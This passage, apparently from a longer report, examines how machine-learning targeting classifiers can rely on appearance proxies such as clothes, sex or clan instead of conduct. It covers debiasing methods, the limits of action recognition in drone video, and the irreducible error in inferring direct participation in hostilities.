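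They then trained a classifier on crops that showed only the animal. It made far fewer errors, but its error rate still rose from 8% at familiar locations to 20% at new ones. Cropping removes most of the background but leaves differences in lighting and camera type. Developers of a targeting system could likewise crop images to show only the person, but the crop would still include the person's clothes. Researchers still use these photographs to test whether a classifier works in new places, for example in *WildIng* (2026).

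### When the data cannot settle the question

In the invented clips, appearance and conduct sometimes disagreed, so the data at least contained evidence about which was more reliable. Suppose that they never disagree. Every attacker in the collection looks like a fighter, and nobody else does. Let *a* be +1 if the person looks like a fighter and −1 if not, and let *c* be the same for conduct. The program computes

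*z* = *w*ₐ*a* + *w*꜀*c*

Because *a* equals *c* in every clip, *z* is always (*w*ₐ + *w*꜀)*a*, so the penalty depends only on the sum of the weights. Three programs with the weights (5, 0), (0, 5) and (2, 3) give identical scores on every clip. But for a civilian who looks like a fighter, *a* is +1 and *c* is −1, and the programs give scores of 0.99, 0.01 and 0.27. A million more clips of the same kind would not help to choose between the programs, because all three would give identical scores on those too.

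When appearance and conduct predict equally well, the program comes to rely more on whichever is easier to learn. Suppose both weights start at zero, and appearance reaches the program as +3 or −3 while conduct reaches it as +1 or −1. Each correction during training changes a weight in proportion to its input, so the weight on appearance grows three times as fast. Since the input for appearance is also three times as large, appearance contributes nine times as much to the score as conduct does.

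D'Amour, Heller and colleagues showed in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) that similar ambiguities are common in practice. They call a training process underspecified if it can produce many programs that do equally well on held-out data but may behave differently elsewhere. They trained one image classifier 50 times, changing only the random numbers used in training. On the standard test, all 50 were right about 76% of the time, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated copies of the pictures, average accuracy fell to 20% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A classifier's score on the standard test did not reliably predict its score on the altered pictures.

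Reliance on sex varied in the same way. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of a language model to judge how similar two sentences were, again changing only the random numbers. All of them matched human ratings about equally well. But the correlation between how strongly a version associated professions with women and the real share of women in those professions was about 0.3 for some versions and 0.7 for others. Two copies of a targeting program could likewise differ in how much they relied on a person's sex, and measuring their accuracy would not reveal it.

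D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification, where the data are ambiguous, from cases where the most accurate program has to use the shortcut, as in the clips with 95% and 90%. Their examples of such cases include a skin cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. If the data are merely ambiguous, developers can choose a program that relies on conduct without losing accuracy on the benchmark. If appearance is the better predictor, they have to accept 90% instead of 95% and persuade the buyer that the lower figure is preferable.

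### Vision-language models

The image classifiers in these experiments learned narrow tasks from labelled pictures. Vision-language models, which answer written questions about images, learn from far larger and more varied collections, which should contain more exceptions to any one pattern. Geirhos and colleagues doubted that size alone would be enough, because even very large datasets contain systematic biases.

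These models can also rely on shortcuts in the question. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey of how researchers test such models, reports that early ones answered "yes" to most yes-or-no questions because that was usually the right answer in the training data. *GridVQA-X* (2026) summarises work showing that models often go straight from a noun, colour or shape to a likely answer, without taking into account how the things in the picture relate to one another. Conduct often consists of such relations, so a model that takes this shortcut could give the same answer for a man beside a rifle as for a man aiming one.

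*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) gives the most direct measurement. It starts from questions about real images that OpenAI's GPT-4o answered wrongly, and keeps the errors that came from a misleading correlation. It identifies 124 kinds of these errors and includes one realistic question and ten synthetic ones for each. The best of 15 models answered 37.1% of the questions correctly.

The researchers had selected the questions for their difficulty, so the 63% figure does not measure how often the models took shortcuts in ordinary cases. It is also from June 2025, and newer models may do much better. But it shows that training on huge general collections had not removed the problem by then.

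### Reweighting groups

The simplest remedy is to group the training examples by label and appearance and give every group equal weight. The invented clips form four groups: fighters who look like fighters, fighters who look like civilians, civilians who look like fighters, and civilians who look like civilians. With equal weights, half the fighters and half the civilians look like fighters. Appearance then provides no evidence, with log-odds of ln(0.5 / 0.5) = 0, while the log-odds for conduct are still 2.20. The program with the lowest average penalty now follows conduct and is right 90% of the time in every group.

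Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, goes further by replacing the average with the worst case:

standard training: minimise the mean penalty over all examples

group DRO: minimise the largest of the groups' mean penalties

Group DRO, as developed by Sagawa and colleagues, keeps a weight for each group and raises it when the program does badly on that group. They found that this fails if the network can memorise the training pictures, because the training loss then falls to almost zero in every group, leaving no worst group to improve. On the hair-colour task, group DRO alone left worst-group accuracy at 41.1%, the same as standard training. It worked once they prevented memorisation by either stopping training early or penalising large network weights.

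Both methods require a group label for each training example, so somebody must record whether the person in each clip looks like a fighter. Developers who want a program to ignore sex, dress and ethnicity must therefore record all three in the dataset, and the methods protect only against proxies that somebody thought to record. The number of groups also doubles with each new yes-or-no trait, so ten traits and one yes-or-no label make 2,048 groups, many of which may be empty.

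A rough record of the proxy may be enough if it is closely related to the real one. In one experiment on hair colour, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the person's sex with whether the person wore lipstick, and added four irrelevant traits such as eyeglasses. Worst-group accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the correct trait and 37.8% for standard training under the same conditions.

Correctly labelled examples of civilians who look like fighters are also hard to find, because these are the people analysts are most likely to mislabel. The smallest group in the Waterbirds dataset had 56 pictures, but their labels were not in dispute.

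Some methods try to find the neglected groups automatically. Just Train Twice trains one network, then trains a second that gives more weight to the examples the first got wrong. Developers therefore don't have to record the proxy for every training example, only for a smaller set they use to tune the method. With targeting data, however, the method could also reinforce labeling errors. If analysts had wrongly recorded a farmer as a fighter, the first network's answer could well differ from that label, and the second network would then be trained to give the wrong label more weight.

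### Retraining the last layer

A less demanding remedy is to retrain only a network's last layer, using the features the network has already learned. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained a network on a version of Waterbirds in which every bird matched its background. Its worst-group accuracy was only 38.4% on ordinary test pictures, but about 94% when the birds were placed on a plain grey background. The network had features that could identify the birds, but it gave the background too much weight when both were present.

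Their method keeps those features but replaces the last layer, the part of the network that weighs them against one another. The new layer learns its weights from a small set of examples in which each group is equally common. In the invented clips, this would mean keeping both readings and learning new weights for them from a few hundred clips in which appearance does not predict conduct. The retraining takes only minutes on one graphics processor, even for large networks.

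The table gives each method's worst-group accuracy on both tasks and its average accuracy on Waterbirds. The two teams' baselines differ because the teams trained their networks differently.

| Method | Waterbirds, worst group | Hair colour, worst group | Waterbirds, average | Proxy labels needed | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 63.7% | 47.8% | 97.0% | None | Sagawa and colleagues |
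| Equal weight for each group | 88.0% | 83.3% | 95.1% | All training data | Sagawa and colleagues |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 93.5% | All training data | Sagawa and colleagues |
| Standard training | 74.9% | 46.9% | 98.1% | None | Kirichenko and colleagues |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 81.1% | 93.3% | A smaller set, for tuning | Kirichenko and colleagues |
| New last layer | 92.9% | 88.3% | 94.2% | A smaller set, for tuning and retraining | Kirichenko and colleagues |

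These gains are large, and average accuracy fell by only a few points. They are good evidence that developers can make a classifier rely on the intended feature when they know what the shortcut is and have examples where it fails. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) stresses the second condition, since the retraining needs a dataset free of the misleading correlation.

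The method also cannot recover information that the network has lost. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this with images made of two halves, an easy one and a hard one, that always agreed during training. When the hard half was a handwritten digit or a piece of clothing, a new last layer could still use it, although the original network had not used it at all. When it was a photograph of a car or a truck, much of the information was gone. Networks sometimes lose useful features before the last layer, so Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, retrained on features from every layer and improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks. Information about conduct is more likely to be lost, as it was for the vehicles, than kept, as it was for the digits, because training would do little to develop features for movement if people's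 clothes were always enough to get the label right.

### Learning from several environments

Other methods are meant to find the shortcut by comparing data from different places, so nobody has to name it first. Suppose appearance matches conduct 95% of the time in one district and 60% in another. The ideal weight for appearance is 2.94 in the first district and 0.41 in the second, while the weight for the conduct reading is 2.20 in both. A feature whose ideal weight changes from place to place is probably a shortcut.

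*Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), by Martin Arjovsky and three colleagues, turned this idea into a training method, usually called IRM. It looks for features on which the same final weights are best in every environment. In practice, it minimises the average over all environments *e* of

*R*ₑ + λ × (slope of *R*ₑ)²

where *R*ₑ is the mean penalty in environment *e*, and the slope is how fast that penalty would change if the final weights changed. The slope is zero when the weights are already the best ones for that environment. A larger λ makes the program give up more accuracy in return for weights that suit every environment.

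The researchers tested IRM by training a program to classify coloured handwritten digits as below five or not, a task much like the invented clips. They reversed a quarter of the labels, so the digit's shape predicted the label only 75% of the time. Colour predicted it 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, but only 10% in the test environment. A program trained the standard way was right 87.4% of the time in training and 17.1% in the test. One trained with IRM was right 70.8% of the time in training and 66.9% in the test, close to the 75% that is possible without colour.

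*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) later showed mathematically that, in the simplest, linear case, the method is sure to find the right rule only if there are more training environments than dimensions in which the misleading features vary. Clothes, vehicles, terrain, weather and companions could easily vary in dozens of dimensions, and each dimension would require another district with reliable labels. With too few environments, a program that uses only misleading features can even appear better than one that uses the right rule.

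For more complex programs such as neural networks, they proved that a program can satisfy IRM almost perfectly, look nearly identical to the right one in training, and be wrong almost every time once the correlations reverse. The proof does not show that training will find such a program, but IRM offers no protection if it does. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, found that the practical version of the method can fail even on very simple problems and do worse than standard training.

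Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz, who had helped develop IRM, then compared standard training with eight methods designed for new environments, including IRM and group DRO. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) reports results from 45,900 networks trained on seven datasets, including Beery's wildlife photographs. No method beat standard training by more than one percentage point on average. On the wildlife photographs, standard training was right 47.2% of the time at new locations, and the best alternative was right 49.3% of the time.

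The comparison also helps explain IRM's earlier success. Every method has settings that developers must choose, such as λ. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose them using data from the training environments, IRM averaged 51.8% on the coloured digits and standard training averaged 52.0%. When they used data from the test environment instead, IRM averaged 70.2% and standard training 58.5%. IRM could therefore help a great deal, but only if developers already had labelled examples from the place where the program would be used, which an army entering a new district would not have.

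Group DRO failed here but helped on Waterbirds because the groups were defined differently. Sagawa and colleagues grouped pictures by bird and background, so giving more weight to the rare groups broke the link between the two. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz grouped theirs by environment. When the environment with reversed colours is the one left for testing, colour predicts the label in both of the others, and it still does however those two are weighted. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports that standard training, IRM and group DRO were each right about 21% of the time on the reversed colours, while the method it proposes reached 59.9%.

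### Counterfactual examples

Developers can also create the missing exceptions themselves by copying each clip, changing the person's clothes, and keeping the act and the label the same. If every clip had such a copy, appearance would match conduct exactly half the time and would no longer be evidence of it. This has the same effect as reweighting, but developers would not need to find many real civilians who look like fighters.

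Results with vision-language models are promising. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* reports that training on synthetic examples that targeted misleading correlations raised accuracy on SpuriVerse to 78.4%, and that the improvement carried over to kinds of correlation absent from the training examples. If that holds more widely, developers would not have to anticipate every proxy. In *Beyond Spurious Signals*, Wu, Huang and Wu (2025) also used counterfactual examples, along with other changes to the model, and outperformed earlier methods at detecting sarcasm and sentiment. Neither experiment involved recognising what people do in video, where a model can name an action from its setting.

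A cruder method is to remove the shortcut from the images. A network that saw only grey versions of the coloured digits was right 73.0% of the time in the test environment, better than IRM. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz say that random changes to training images, such as altered colours and crops, can also remove features, and that this works if the practitioner is lucky enough to remove the right ones. Turning video grey would hide the colour of a uniform, but not its cut or a person's sex or age.

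Developers who use edited clips must also decide what the label means. The label "firing at troops" should stay the same when an editor replaces a uniform with a farmer's clothes, but the label "may lawfully be attacked" should sometimes change, because an enemy soldier asleep in his uniform is a lawful target and a farmer asleep in the same place is not. A program that had learned to ignore clothes would lose legitimate evidence of the soldier's status, so developers would have to separate judgments about conduct from judgments about membership before deciding which features to remove.

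## Recognising actions in video

The only reason the most accurate program relied on appearance in the invented clips was that it read conduct less reliably. How well real programs read conduct from video therefore affects both what they can learn about a person's acts and how strongly training leads them to rely on the person's clothes.

### From pixels to a named action

Systems that recognise actions in video commonly work in several stages. A detector draws boxes around the people and objects it finds in each frame. A tracker links the boxes from frame to frame, so that a man who comes out of a door and walks to a truck keeps the same identification number. A pose estimator may then mark his shoulders, elbows, wrists and other joints. Finally, a clip classifier takes a few seconds of video, often cropped around the man, and scores every action on a fixed list, such as walking, digging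 or lifting a box.

Each stage depends on the one before, so errors accumulate. If the detector finds the man 95% of the time, the tracker follows him correctly in 90% of those cases, and the classifier names his act correctly in 85% of what remains, the whole system is right about 73% of the time. Tracking errors can be especially harmful. If two men cross paths and the tracker swaps the ID numbers it gave them, the system will attribute one man's gunshot to the other.

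Because a classifier picks the highest-scoring action from a fixed list, it may label a plumber kneeling at a roadside as "burying an object" if the list doesn't include "mending a pipe". Even with a suitable list, accuracy can vary widely with the encoder, the network that turns a clip into features. *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (2026) compares five video encoders on Something-Something v2, a collection of short clips of people doing simple things to everyday objects. Accuracy was 71.8% with the best encoder and 29.9% with the worst.

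Vision-language models replace the list with a written question. An encoder converts a sample of frames into features, a connecting layer puts these into a form that a language model can process, and the language model writes the answer. An analyst could ask whether the man on the left is putting a box into the truck or taking it out. But Osmanli, Cheng and Gong (2026), in *Grounding Video Reasoning in Physical Signals*, point out that a model can correctly answer a question about pouring or a collision from regularities in the text, yet fail to locate the event in time or space. If there are six men in a courtyard, a targeting system has to identify which man performed the act as well as what the act was.

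### What distance, angle and sampling remove

If each pixel of a drone's video covered 5 cm, a standing man seen from the side would be about 35 pixels tall. From directly overhead, his shoulders would be about 10 pixels across, and a 90 cm rifle would be a line 18 pixels long and one or two wide. A length of pipe would look much the same. At 20 cm per pixel, the rifle would be only four or five pixels long, and the detector would have little evidence to use except how the man is carrying it.

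The view from above also hides how high a weapon is held. A man with a rifle at his shoulder and a man holding one level at his waist both appear as a figure with a line pointing forward, though only the first is taking aim. Pistols are harder still, because someone photographing a building with a phone holds a small dark object out in front of him with both hands, just as someone pointing a pistol does.

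People also see weapons where there are none. Soldiers in Afghanistan mistook girls with sickles for armed men, and an aircraft crew over Uruzgan counted three rifles in a convoy that had none. A weapon detector is likely to make the same mistakes unless its training pictures include many people holding tools, phones and cameras. Without those pictures, it can match the training labels well enough by classifying anyone holding something long and dark as armed.

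Thermal cameras work in the dark because they record heat instead of reflected light. They don't record colour, so their images lose the pattern of a uniform, a red cross on an armband, and most of what distinguishes a white flag from any other piece of cloth. Trees, roofs, vehicles and other people can also hide the part of the body needed to recognise an action, such as the hands.

Vision-language models can also miss brief actions because they usually process only some of a video's frames. A model that takes 32 frames from a ten-minute video gets one about every 19 seconds, so a man could throw something between two frames. *Video-Index* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) audited 115 sets of test questions about videos. In 30 of these sets the videos averaged at least five minutes, and on 18 of those 30, giving a model more frames raised its score by at least five percentage points. In a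 comparison using a different model, sharper frames helped more than extra frames on 11 test sets, extra frames helped more on 3, and there was little difference on the rest. Recognising a rifle that is only four pixels long requires sharper frames, while catching a throw that lasts half a second requires more frames. A drone with a limited radio link may not be able to send both.

### Surveillance and drone footage

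Most action datasets consist of internet videos or of clips that volunteers filmed at close range. VIRAT, a public collection of surveillance video, is closer to the video that armed forces use. Much of it comes from fixed cameras overlooking places such as car parks. Its labels include getting into a vehicle and loading or unloading one, which are the kinds of action that the operators in Kabul misinterpreted.

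The US National Institute of Standards and Technology used VIRAT in its ActEV evaluations. These tested systems for DIVA, a programme to detect activities automatically in surveillance video, run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. The systems had to find activities in continuous footage, which is harder than naming the activity in a clip trimmed to show only that activity. One measure was the share of activities a system missed when its threshold allowed 0.15 false alarms a minute, or nine an hour, for each kind of activity.

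For UAV-Human, another public dataset, researchers filmed 155 kinds of action from a drone, by day and by night. The drone flew only a few metres up, so good results on this dataset would not show that a program could recognise the same acts from a Predator's altitude. A change of camera position alone can increase errors. In Beery's wildlife photographs, moving to new cameras in the same region roughly doubled the error rate.

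URSA (Urban Reconnaissance through Supervised Autonomy), a programme of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, was meant to use robots on the ground and in the air to prompt people and use their responses to help separate hostile people from innocent ones. In a scenario DARPA gave to prospective contractors, a person walks towards a military installation away from the usual footpaths, hears a warning from a drone's loudspeaker and runs into a building.

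Prompting people can produce better evidence than watching them, because hostile and peaceful people may respond differently, but the response is informative only to the extent that they do. Many civilians would run from an armed force's drone that shouted at them, particularly if they did not understand the language. The scenario describes what the system is meant to do, and measuring its error rate would require tests on frightened people who did not know what they were supposed to do.

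### Naming the action from the setting

Researchers call it static bias when a video model names an action from the background, objects or clothing instead of the movement. In *RESOUND* (2018), Li, Li and Vasconcelos proposed a way to measure how far a dataset permits this. One trains a classifier to name the actions using only a static feature, such as the type of place, and compares its accuracy with guessing:

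bias = ln(accuracy from the static feature alone / accuracy of guessing)

A bias of zero means the feature doesn't help. Choi, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Why Can't I Dance in the Mall?*, applied the measure to UCF-101, a standard collection of 101 kinds of action. They took a network trained to recognise places, left its features unchanged, and trained a simple classifier on them to name the actions. The classifier was right 59.7% of the time, against 1.0% for guessing, which gives a bias of 4.09. Basketball is mostly played on basketball courts, so a program can often identify the sport from the setting alone.

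The same formula works for clothes. In the invented clips, predictions from appearance alone were right 95% of the time and guesses would be right 50% of the time, so the bias is ln(0.95 / 0.50) = 0.64. With only two equally common answers, the highest possible value is ln 2, or 0.69, so 0.64 is close to the maximum even though it is much smaller than 4.09. Developers of a targeting dataset could calculate this figure before training anything, but only for traits they had thought to record.

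A high bias shows only that a program could succeed without using movement. Mimetics, a set of clips showing actions outside their usual context, provides more direct evidence of whether programs actually ignore it. *Learning De-biased Representations with Biased Representations* (2019) reports that a network designed to process movement correctly classified 54.5% of ordinary clips from the Kinetics dataset but only 18.9% of the Mimetics clips. A similar network designed for still images scored 50.7% and 18.4%. Actions out of context may be harder to recognise, so the drop alone proves little. The two networks' similar scores are stronger evidence, because the one designed to use movement got almost no benefit from it.

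Both networks are old and small, but vision-language models may have had the same problem in 2024. Their test scores could not rule it out. *Lost in Time* (Cores, Dorkenwald and colleagues, 2024) examined MVBench, a widely used test of video understanding. On its questions about fine-grained actions, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 51% with the video and 49% with a single random frame, while guessing would score 25%. On questions that offered an action and its opposite, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro did better without the video (85.5%) than with it (64.5%), because many of the wrong answers made no sense, such as one that involved removing something "into" something.

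Newer tests have the same problem. On 35 of the 115 test sets that Song and colleagues audited, programs that saw no frames came close to the accuracy of a model that had the full video. On the 51 where they tried both shuffling the frames and shortening the video, a model given 32 frames in random order kept a median of 96% of its accuracy, and one given a continuous tenth of the video kept 78%. Fifteen of the audited test sets were presented in their papers as measures of reasoning about time, and on 6 of these, shuffling the frames lowered the score by less than a tenth.

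Shuffling does not remove all information about time, because a capable model might sometimes work out the original order from the frames. Even so, a seller who reports high accuracy on most of these tests has not shown that the product can distinguish loading a truck from unloading it.

### Tests that require movement

Better tests make static cues useless. Cores and colleagues built TVBench from ten tasks in which the wrong answers fit the same scene as the right one. For example, a model may have to tell putting on a jacket from taking it off. Tarsier-34B, the best model in their original comparison, averaged 55.5%, where guessing would give 33.3%. Its score fell to 38.0% when they shuffled the frames and to 27.2% when they played the videos backwards. The drop was larger on pairs of opposite actions, from 84.4% on normal videos to 55.6% on shuffled ones and 19.1% on reversed ones. A person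 putting on a jacket appears to be taking it off when the video is reversed, so the low score on reversed videos is good evidence that the model was using movement.

*A Shortcut-aware Video-QA Benchmark for Physical Understanding via Minimal Video Pairs* (Krojer, Komeili and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that matches each video with a very similar one for which the same question has the opposite answer. A model gets credit only if it answers correctly for both videos. A model that relies on the setting will tend to give the same answer for both and get no credit. When the test appeared, the best open model scored 40.2%.

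*TimeBlind* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests models on pairs of videos, with two questions about each video, and requires all four answers to be right. In one pair, a person shakes a cup in the first video and holds it still in the second.

| Test | Guessing | People | High score | Model and date of score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TVBench | 33.3% | 94.8% | 87.4% | Gemini 4 Carbon, November 2026 |
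| Minimal Video Pairs | 25% | 92.9% | 58.1% | V-JEPA-LM, an open model, November 2026 |
| TimeBlind | 6.3% | 98.2% | 48.2% | Gemini 3 Pro, February 2026 |

The best score on TVBench rose from 55.5% to 87.4% in two years, and GPT-6.1 Sol scores 86.7%. The TimeBlind score is for a model that Google has since replaced, and the Minimal Video Pairs score is for a small model that anyone can download, so the current leading models may do much better on both. The older results therefore don't show that machines cannot recognise movement.

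The models' mistakes suggest which acts are hard to recognise. On TimeBlind, Gemini 3 Pro got 49.5% of the items about single events right, but only 37.3% of those about how an event unfolds, such as whether a movement is fast or slow, forceful or gentle. GPT-5 got 58.3% and 32.4%. Li and colleagues gave the models one frame per second by default, which must make speed harder to judge, although they report that performance stayed poor with more frames. A system would need to make distinctions of this kind to tell a man throwing an object from one dropping it.

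People answer 94.8% of TVBench's questions correctly. If a program read conduct that accurately on a yes-or-no question, the log-odds from conduct would be 2.90, slightly below the 2.94 from appearance in the invented clips. Even a program that read conduct as well as a person would therefore follow appearance when the two disagreed.

### Average and consistent accuracy

A drone may watch the same man for an hour while a program classifies him thousands of times. The program's average accuracy doesn't show whether it would give the same answer each time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of consistency using text and still images instead of video. It arranged 544 questions that most people find easy in groups of four close variants. To pass a group, a model had to answer all four variants correctly on each of four tries, for a total of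 16 correct answers.

The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but on average they passed only 85.8% of the groups of four variants. GPT-6.2 Astra, the most consistent, was right 97.8% of the time on a single try and passed 92.4% of the groups. For Claude Opus 5.5 the figures were 91.2% and 63.0%, though refusals to answer account for about four points of that drop. In most of the groups where a leading model failed, it made errors on just one variant, so it could do the task but went wrong when a detail changed.

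Errors in visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers. The largest category, at 31%, was misjudging a position, direction or path, and another 23% were errors in counting objects. In 16% of the failures, counting each pairing of question and model separately, the mistake involved something partly hidden or overlapping. An AI model sorted the errors into these categories, but a second model reached almost the same figure for perception. Questions of these types include which way a rifle points, how many people are in a courtyard and what a man behind a car is holding.

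Giving a model more time to reason did not help much on visual questions. When Kelly and colleagues raised Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high effort, the share of groups it passed rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and algorithmic questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual ones. They had chosen questions that some earlier model had got wrong, so these error rates would not carry over to ordinary images. The contrast between the two kinds is harder to dismiss, because they chose both in the same way.

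Small inconsistencies matter more when a system checks repeatedly. Suppose it wrongly reports "aiming a weapon" in 1% of its checks on a harmless man, and any such report sets off an alarm. If the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 100 checks would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real errors tend to cluster, because a walking stick that resembles a rifle now will probably still resemble one a second later. Requiring several reports in a row before the alarm sounds therefore filters out momentary errors but not persistent ones.

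### Training models to use movement

Choi and colleagues tried to stop a network from relying on scenery by adding two penalties during training. One applied when a second program could identify the type of place from the network's features. The other applied when the network was confident about an action in videos where they had covered up all the people. With both penalties, the second program's accuracy fell from 29.7% to 2.9%, so the features had lost most of their information about scenery.

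The benefit for recognising actions was smaller. After further training on new datasets, accuracy rose from 83.5% to 84.5% on UCF-101, from 53.6% to 56.7% on a set of 51 everyday actions, and from 18.0% to 20.5% on a set of dives. Relative to the original accuracy, the gain was largest on the dives, where the scenery is least informative because the background is nearly always a pool. One would expect this if the network had started to rely more on the people in the videos.

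Neither penalty discourages reliance on clothes. Covering a person hides his uniform along with his movements, so a network that identified actions by uniforms would be uncertain about the covered videos, as intended, and would not be penalised. Choi and colleagues say they addressed only bias from scenery and left biases from objects and people to later work.

*Learning De-biased Representations with Biased Representations* describes a less specific remedy, which trains a video network to represent clips differently from a network that can use only still images. This could in principle discourage any static shortcut, including clothes. It raised accuracy on Mimetics from 18.9% to 22.4% without lowering accuracy on ordinary clips, but most of the problem remains.

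The best recent results come from experiments that change the movement in a video and keep everything else the same. Kim, Kim and Choi (2026), in *V-JEPA-LM*, first tested whether a vision-language model could judge the relative speed of two copies of a clip. A simple classifier recovered the right answer from the video encoder's features 86.7% of the time, and from the output of the connecting layer 83.5% of the time. The model's own answers were right 33.7% of the time, no better than guessing among three options. The network's features contained the information but its answers did not reflect it, as in Kirichenko's experiments with birds.

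They then added examples made by reversing, mirroring, speeding up or otherwise altering existing videos. A clip of someone opening a rice cooker, played backwards, becomes a clip of someone closing it. The person, clothes and kitchen are the same, so the clips differ only in movement. These examples made up about 6% of the training data and raised accuracy on the speed questions to 92.8%. An encoder that processes each frame separately gained far less from the same examples, because its features contained much less information about speed.

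Playing a video backwards can change the act while keeping the people's clothes the same. Footage of men loading a truck would become footage of the same men unloading it. This takes less work than editing a person's clothes and leaving the act unchanged. Developers would have to reverse loading and unloading clips equally often, or the classifier might learn to treat dust that falls upwards as a sign of unloading. The method does not work for acts that make no sense in reverse, such as firing a rifle.

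Natural videos also remain harder than the altered clips. One of Kim and colleagues' models answered correctly on both the original and the reversed version of a natural video 47.7% of the time. Other open models of that size scored at most 35.4%.

A more drastic option is to discard the picture and give the classifier only the positions of the person's joints. Developers can also paste people onto random backgrounds, so that the setting no longer predicts the act. Each of these methods removes only some proxies, and some methods also remove facts that the law treats as relevant.

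| Method | Proxies removed | Proxies that may remain | Legally relevant facts lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint positions only | Clothes, skin colour, terrain, vehicles | Age and sex, through build and gait | Weapons, tools, uniforms, medical emblems, white flags |
| Random backgrounds | Terrain, buildings, district | Clothes, age, sex, carried objects | Closeness to the fighting, what a person is digging beside |
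| Penalties for recognising the scene | Type of place | Clothes, age, sex, carried objects | Much of the same information about place |
| Reversed and re-timed copies | Any static feature, for acts that can be altered this way | All of them, for other acts | None |

Joint positions are attractive because they come closest to isolating conduct from identity. A moving skeleton would still show raised hands, a throw or a crawl, whatever the person was wearing. But a person aiming a rifle has much the same skeleton pose as one aiming a camera with a long lens, and a person digging could be burying a bomb or clearing an irrigation ditch. Most acts that count as direct participation in hostilities involve an object, a place or another person, and joint positions leave out objects and places.

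Developers could instead use separate programs to identify objects, the place, and movement from joint positions, each with its own error rate. An analyst could then see that "aiming" came from the position of a man's arms while the object in his hands was uncertain. If the developers then trained another program to merge the three results into a single score, it could again learn to rely mostly on whichever result best predicted the labels.

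## Inferring purpose, causation and surrender from behaviour

A man cuts through the fence of a military base at night, loads crates of rifles into a van and drives away. If he plans to sell the rifles at a market, he is a thief, and guards may use force against him only under the rules of policing or self-defence. If he is taking them to the enemy, he is taking a direct part in hostilities, and soldiers may attack him until he has finished. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper first published in October 2025, uses a similar theft to show how far the legal answer depends on context. A program that recognised every movement correctly would describe both cases the same way.

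Under the ICRC's 2009 guidance, belligerent nexus depends on the purpose of the operation, not on a person's motive. The paper makes motive sound decisive by contrasting stealing for personal gain with stealing to help the enemy. A man who steals rifles because an armed group has paid him acts for personal gain, but he would probably be taking a direct part in hostilities because the rifles still go to the group. An attacker needs to know where the rifles are going, and might learn that from a phone call or the van's route without having to infer the man's motive.

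### The lowest possible error

Suppose investigators later trace 100 of these thefts and find that the rifles went to the enemy in 70 and to the market in 30. If all 100 looked alike on video, a rule that uses only the video has to give the same answer every time. Answering "participant" would be wrong 30 times, answering "not a participant" would be wrong 70 times, and guessing at random would fall in between on average. With only the video, neither a program with more training data nor an analyst with more experience could get the error rate below 30%.

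To put this generally, let *X* be what the observer sees, and let *p*(*X*) be the share of people producing that observation who really are participating. The better of the two answers is wrong with probability *p* or 1 − *p*, whichever is smaller. Averaging over everything the observer might see gives

lowest possible error = E[min(*p*(*X*), 1 − *p*(*X*))]

where E stands for the expected value. Statisticians call this the irreducible error, or Bayes error. It is zero only if every observation settles the question one way or the other. An observer with better information would have a different *X* and could have a lower minimum.

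The formula treats flagging a thief and missing a supplier as equally bad. A rule that never flags anyone would be wrong 70 times out of 100 but would not get any thieves killed, so an army might reasonably prefer it to the rule that is wrong 30 times. The 70% figure also applies only to a particular place and time. In a district where most thieves are smugglers, perhaps only 20 of the 100 would supply the enemy. A program that kept answering "participant" would then be wrong 80 times, even though the movements were the same as in its training data.

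### What more context adds

Suppose a drone now follows the vans. Sixty drive into an enemy-held valley, and 57 of those supply the enemy. The other 40 drive to a market town, where 13 deliver their rifles to a dealer who works for the enemy. The best rule flags the first group and clears the second, so it wrongly flags 3 vans and wrongly clears 13, making 16 errors instead of 30. Intercepted calls might then identify some of the 13.

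Extra information can't raise the lowest possible error, because a rule doesn't have to use it. But it doesn't always lower that error, as the microphone in this table shows.

| Information added to the video | How the 100 thefts divide | Fewest errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70 suppliers and 30 sellers | 30 |
| A microphone picks up one of two accents | 40 and 10; 30 and 20 | 30 |
| The van's route | 57 and 3; 13 and 27 | 16 |
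| The thief's clan | 54 and 6; 16 and 24 | 22 |

The microphone separates a group that is 80% suppliers from one that is 60% suppliers. The best answer for both groups is still "participant", so the number of errors stays the same.

People may also fail to use the context they have, as the operators in Kabul did when they took Zemari Ahmadi's stops as further evidence against him.

Some context arrives too late to inform a decision to attack. A van's route, for example, isn't fully known until its driver has completed it. Judgments about causation have the same problem. An ammunition driver's legal position depends on how fighters will use his load, but the attacker has to decide while the truck is still on the road. Waiting for the delivery could settle the question, but by then the fighters would have the ammunition and the driver might have regained his protection from attack.

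The last row of the table uses an identity proxy, the thief's clan. Knowing it cuts the errors from 30 to 22, and the formula counts this as the same kind of improvement as knowing his route. But the program would flag all six sellers from the first clan, wherever they took the rifles, and clear all 16 suppliers from the second.

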